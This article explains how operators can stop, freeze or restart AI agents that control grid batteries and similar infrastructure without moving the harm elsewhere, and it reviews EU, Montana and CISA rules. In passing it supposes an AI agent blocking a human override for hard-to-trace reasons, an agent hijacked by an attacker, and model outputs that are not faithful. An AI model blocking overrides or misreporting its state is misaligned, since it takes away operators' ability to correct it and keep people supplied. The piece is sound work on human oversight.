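In a more recent failure, an automated controller stopped staff from intervening. Early on 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut the main power supply to a data centre in Google's London region. Staff had disconnected a second supply for repairs, but the controller's sensor was on the wrong side of the open switch and still detected voltage. According to Google Cloud, the controller therefore never started the emergency generators. Staff then tried to transfer the load remotely, but the same reading caused the controller to block the transfer.

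The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the fault. Staff restored utility power at 07:54, an hour after the fault, by switching the site to a standby supply. By then, automatic failover had moved work from the failed data centre into the region's other zones. These ran short of capacity, so customers with nothing in the failed zone also saw delays and errors. Engineers let traffic back in gradually after checking the storage, and most services had recovered by 13:08.

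A controller that blocks dangerous commands is usually a good thing. The interlocking at Bad Aibling was right to block the dispatcher, but the controller in London was wrong to block the staff. An operator can't tell from the block alone which situation they are in, and may have only minutes to find out. Google's engineers could trace the controller's mistake to the position of one sensor and the program that read it. If an AI agent blocked an override, its reason might be much harder to find.

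## How can an AI agent on shared infrastructure be stopped or corrected without moving the harm?

Operators can usually stop an AI agent without moving the harm if something simpler is ready to take over its work at once. Preparing this fallback takes effort and some money or capacity. There are no published trials on AI agents that run live infrastructure, so the evidence for how to do it comes from failures of older controllers and from calculation.

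### Stopping a battery agent

Suppose an area uses 1,000 megawatts in the early evening. Thirty battery sites of 10 megawatts each supply 300 megawatts, and one AI agent decides when they charge and discharge. The other 700 megawatts arrive over a line that can safely carry 900, and a relay disconnects the line if it carries more than that for ten minutes. This example leaves out other faults on the line.

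An operator notices the agent making strange trades and stops it. If the batteries stop too, the line has to carry the full 1,000 megawatts. Ten minutes later the relay disconnects the line, the whole area loses power, and the grid at the other end suddenly has 1,000 megawatts too much.

Now suppose the operator freezes the agent's decisions, and a simple controller takes over the batteries. It measures the flow on the line and discharges the batteries just enough to keep that flow at 900 megawatts, which currently takes 100 megawatts. Meanwhile, a gas plant takes an hour to start up. Once the plant supplies 200 megawatts, the batteries can switch off and the line carries 800 megawatts.

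The controller shouldn't simply repeat the agent's last command. If the batteries have 150 megawatt-hours left, they can supply 300 megawatts for only 30 minutes, and the line would then be overloaded for the half hour before the gas plant was ready. At 100 megawatts, they last 90 minutes. If demand rose by 50 megawatts, the batteries would have to supply 150 and would last exactly the hour the plant needs.

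### A safe state for the whole system

The safe state for this agent changes with demand:

| Demand in the area | Battery output needed to protect the line | Can the batteries stop at once? |
|---|---|---|
| 850 MW | None | Yes |
| 1,000 MW | 100 MW | No |
| 1,150 MW | 250 MW | No |
| 1,250 MW | 350 MW, more than the batteries can supply | No, and the area already needs another plant or load shedding |

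In Spain in 2025, plants that disconnected to protect themselves pushed up the voltage at other plants, which is why safety should be defined for the whole system. Instruments recorded the voltage rising as the plants dropped out, so the evidence for this is good. If the batteries also help control voltage, they have to keep doing so under the simple controller.

Grid operators already have a suitable test, the N-1 criterion. Applying it in the usual way, they would test the loss of one battery site at a time, see 10 megawatts added to the line and find no problem. But all thirty sites depend on one agent, so they can fail together. Operators should add the agent's sudden loss to the failures they test. This is worth doing even if nobody ever overrides the agent, because a crash would have the same effect.

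The area could pass this test in three ways, each with a different cost:

- Run another 100 megawatts of generation whenever demand reaches 1,000. An instant stop is then harmless, but the area burns extra fuel every evening.
- Install the simple controller. It needs enough stored energy to supply 100 megawatts for an hour, so the agent has to leave 100 megawatt-hours in the batteries that the owner could otherwise sell.
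- Set up a relay to disconnect 100 megawatts of customers if the batteries stop. This is cheap until someone uses it, and then a tenth of the area's demand goes without power.

The fallback also has to work when the agent is not working. At Google's London data centre in October 2026, one badly placed sensor stopped the generators from starting and blocked the staff's attempt to intervene. The battery controller should therefore have its own meter on the line and not run on the same cloud service as the agent.

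### From freezing to full stop

Operators can sometimes stop only part of an agent. British signallers often block the routing software at one signal while it keeps working elsewhere, and Amazon's engineers turned off one faulty function in 2025 while the rest of the service ran. Narrow overrides should do less harm because operators don't have to replace the parts that keep running, but the evidence for this is fairly thin. It comes mainly from a small simulator experiment and a company's account of its own recovery.

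| Step | What happens to the agent | Battery output | Flow on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | It loses one power, such as trading with other regions | 300 MW | 700 MW |
| Freeze | It makes no new decisions, and the simple controller takes over | 100 MW | 900 MW |
| Full stop after handover | It loses all access once the gas plant is running | None | 800 MW |
| Emergency stop | It loses all access at once, and a relay disconnects 100 MW of customers | None | 900 MW |

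CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, supports the second step. It recommends failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control, and thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low. The battery operator could set the controller to take over automatically if the line passes 880 megawatts while the agent is still charging the battery.

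Freezing an agent can leave its commitments unmet. If the agent has to renew a request every hour, someone else must renew or cancel it while the agent is frozen. The operator therefore needs a list of the agent's open commitments, stored outside the agent, with a person or program responsible for each. Keeping that list complete could take more work than any other part of the design if the agent can send requests to many other systems.

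More steps also take more work to build and test, and they make it easier to choose the wrong one in a hurry. Most control rooms probably need only two buttons, one to freeze and one for an emergency stop. Staff can handle the other steps through ordinary menus.

### Checking side effects and telling others

Joining the busbars at Landesbergen in 2006 made the overload worse, and a calculation would have predicted this. That is strong evidence for a quick check, but the dispatchers had only three minutes left to act. Software should therefore run the calculation continuously, before anyone wants to stop the agent. The battery operator's screen could always show the current result, such as "If the batteries stop now, the line will carry 1,000 megawatts, 100 over its limit."

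This check takes little computation in the battery example because it is a single addition. It is much harder for an agent that also switches lines. If such an agent acts every ten seconds, a result that is five minutes old is 30 actions out of date. Slowing the agent down so that the check can keep up would be a sensible precaution, though it would lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

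Neighbours and other agents also need to know about the stop. In 2006, E.ON notified its neighbours too late for them to reduce trade.

Suppose a second agent manages electric car charging that uses 50 of the area's 1,000 megawatts. If it gets a message and pauses the charging, the batteries have to supply only 50 megawatts and can last three hours. Without the message, it might start charging another 50 megawatts of cars, and the batteries would then have to supply 150 megawatts and last only one hour. CISA recommends listing the components that rely on an AI system, and that list would also show who should get the message.

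A warning can do harm if everyone reacts to it the same way, as trading firms did to falling prices in the 2010 flash crash. It should therefore include how long the stop may last and what each recipient should do. The system should send it automatically at the moment of the stop, without waiting for replies. Recipients must be able to confirm that the warning is genuine, or an attacker could use false ones to disrupt the grid.

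### Whose instruction wins

After the collision over Überlingen, the aviation authorities set a rule for which instruction pilots must follow when two conflict. Evidence that the rule works is limited, but in a 2005 near miss under Zurich air traffic control, a crew used it to ignore a controller's mistaken instruction.

For the batteries, the grid's control room could rank above the owner, and the owner above the agent. An instruction to stop the agent should override any instruction to let it continue, whoever gives it. The control room would then decide how much power the batteries supply. A narrow exception would let staff at a burning battery site disconnect it without asking anyone, since disconnecting one site adds only 10 megawatts to the line.

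A fixed ranking also means that people will sometimes have to obey a wrong order from the person at the top. In Louisiana in 2025, Entergy had to cut off customers on MISO's order although its own models showed another solution. Following a clear rule is still better than arguing while the line is overloaded.

The nickel crisis of 2022 supports a different rule for removing limits, since junior staff at the London Metal Exchange could switch off both price bands at night without asking a manager. Citigroup provides the best evidence for limits that one person can't remove. Its hard blocks stopped more than half of a mistaken order after the trader had clicked past the warnings.

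In the battery example, one hard limit could forbid charging whenever the line carries more than 850 megawatts. Lifting it should take two people, including a senior one the night staff can reach by phone. Each limit needs its own switch, and any exemption should expire automatically so that it isn't forgotten, as one at Citigroup was for two years. The drawback is that a badly chosen limit stays in force longer. Stopping the agent should never require a second person, so that a junior operator working alone at night can do it.

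### Restarting and rehearsing

Restarting the agent can cause the overload that a careful stop avoided. By the time the gas plant is running, the batteries have discharged 100 megawatt-hours. If the agent tries to recharge them as quickly as possible, it will draw 300 megawatts, and the line will have to carry 1,100 megawatts. Charging at 100 megawatts keeps the line at 900 but takes an hour instead of 20 minutes, ignoring losses.

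The main reason to restart in stages is the overload of Google's database in June 2025. Amazon's slower restart that October went better, although the two failures differed in other ways. The battery agent could first make recommendations that nobody carries out, then control five sites, then all thirty. It should also discard its old plan and start from fresh readings. Operators who install an earlier version need to check which requests are still arriving, because Knight Capital's rollback in 2012 made old code respond to new orders. These precautions reduce the owner's trading income and keep the gas plant running longer.

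Staff need practice at stopping the agent. In Ohio in 2003, the operators who failed to shed load had never trained for emergencies on a simulator. Training might not have changed the outcome, but staff seem unlikely to manage a handover in ten minutes if they have never done one before. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

A live rehearsal at 850 megawatts would be safe but would show little about what happens at 1,000. Staff could practise the harder case on a simulator and then try it once on the real system with the gas plant already running. Noticing that the agent needs stopping is a separate skill. A guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the AI deliberately gives some wrong answers in a test environment to see whether staff catch them.

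### Could these safeguards delay an urgent stop?

The main objection to these checks is that each one gives people a reason to delay stopping the agent. Suppose an attacker takes over the agent and makes it charge the batteries at 300 megawatts, raising the load on the line to 1,300 megawatts. An abrupt stop would bring that down to 1,000, which is still too much but far better. Spending five minutes studying the side effects of stopping would be a mistake, because the line would carry the extra 300 megawatts in the meantime.

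Safeguards can also become an excuse not to stop the agent. The batteries' owner loses money whenever the agent is off and can always say that this evening is a bad time to stop it. The argument gets stronger the longer the agent runs, because staff forget how to manage without it and other systems come to depend on it. If the owner never pays for a fallback, it can then truthfully say that stopping the agent would be dangerous.

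One answer is that a person must always be able to halt an agent at once. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" that would always let an authorised person "pause or shut down a model mid-task". *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants companies to treat advanced models like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. The controls on what a model can do should therefore sit outside the model.

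This is a good argument against making a stop depend on the agent's cooperation. A program that decides whether a stop is safe can be wrong, as the controller in London was. With an AI agent, the program may also be relying on information from the agent itself, and Nadella notes that nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful.

But stopping the model doesn't remove the need to supply the area with power. A train can brake almost anywhere because the signals behind it keep the next train away. The simple controller has a similar job on the grid, keeping the area supplied when the model stops.

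The two views are therefore compatible if the stop is unconditional and the fallback is ready beforehand. The operator presses the button without checking anything, the agent immediately loses control of the batteries, and the simple controller takes over. The checks apply to the fallback and the restart instead. Nadella's own principles allow for this. According to Constantin, one of them is never to let an important outcome depend on a single model.

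If the operator doesn't trust the fallback either, perhaps because the attacker may have reached it too, the emergency stop is useful even though it disconnects customers. Disconnecting 100 megawatts of customers for an hour withholds 100 megawatt-hours, while a five-hour blackout of the whole area would withhold 5,000. By that measure, the emergency stop is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the blackout by more than two percentage points.

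A deadline would make it harder to excuse delaying a full stop. The system could move from a freeze to a full stop after 75 minutes unless a named manager extends the freeze and records the reason. The gas plant should be running by then, and the batteries would still have 15 minutes of energy left. If the plant failed to start, the deadline could arrive at a bad moment, so the relay that disconnects customers should also be ready.

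If nobody can build a fallback that the operator trusts, the agent should control only as much as the area can withstand losing without warning. This limits what the agent can do, but it lets the operator stop the agent in an emergency without moving the harm elsewhere.

### What the rules require

The EU and Montana have passed laws that cover some AI in critical infrastructure, but neither law clearly requires operators to consider how stopping an AI system would affect neighbours.

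| Rule | Is it binding? | Must people be able to stop the AI? | What must happen to the rest of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for most new high-risk systems in infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Yes | The AI must halt "in a safe state", which the article does not define |
| Montana's 2025 law | Yes | No such duty | The deployer must write a risk management policy |
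| Montana's bill as introduced | Never became law | Yes, within a reasonable time | The deployer would have had to consider disruption and test a fallback |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | Recommended | The AI should fail without disrupting critical operations |

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, current as of 27 July 2026, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to override or reverse its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

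"The system" here literally means the AI system, so an agent that shut down properly while the line overloaded might comply. But under the same article, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which supports the wider reading. AESIA explains the stop requirement as a mechanism or procedure for deactivating the system, without addressing what makes the resulting state safe. Its guide mentions a European standard on human oversight, still under development in December 2025, that might settle the question.

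The law firm Cooley explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Most systems in use before 2 December 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make theirs comply. This article might therefore never require a private company that installed the battery agent in 2026 to give it a stop button.

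The agent might not count as high-risk. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, an infrastructure AI is high-risk only if it is a "safety component" and its user is an officially designated critical entity. A safety component directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, which excludes systems that merely optimise performance or cost. Keeping the line within its limit would probably make an agent a safety component, while trading battery power for profit probably would not, and the same agent could well do both.

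The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how the draft treats indirect harm. AI that adjusts traffic lights counts as high-risk, but AI that forecasts grid imbalances doesn't, because it has no direct link to the potential harm. Yet according to the page, a malfunction in the forecasting system could mislead market participants and affect the grid's stability. Harm in coupled systems often spreads through indirect links like this one, though the distinction may be practical for regulation. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers AI agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

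Montana nearly required many of the safeguards needed in the battery example. Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return control to people. They would also have had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt before carrying one out, and annually test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

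MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that Montana legislators removed the shutdown duty before passing the bill. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the deployer now has to write a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The deployer may write it after deploying the AI, and a plan written under federal requirements is enough. A good policy could still include a stop and a fallback, but the law doesn't require either. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that US lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026.

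The most practical official advice is voluntary. CISA and its partners tell infrastructure operators to add ways of bypassing or replacing an AI system to their existing safety procedures. They also advise operators to keep a person involved when AI actively controls equipment, and to agree with vendors on when staff can switch AI features off. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They mention that AI could raise the risk of cascading failure by tying actions more closely together, but most of their advice concerns the operator's own site.

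In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies followed this with guidance on AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance from the "Five Eyes" countries specifically on that subject. Without waiting for a new law, an operator can use the contracts that connect the batteries to the grid to require that neighbours be told about a stop and to settle whose instruction takes priority.
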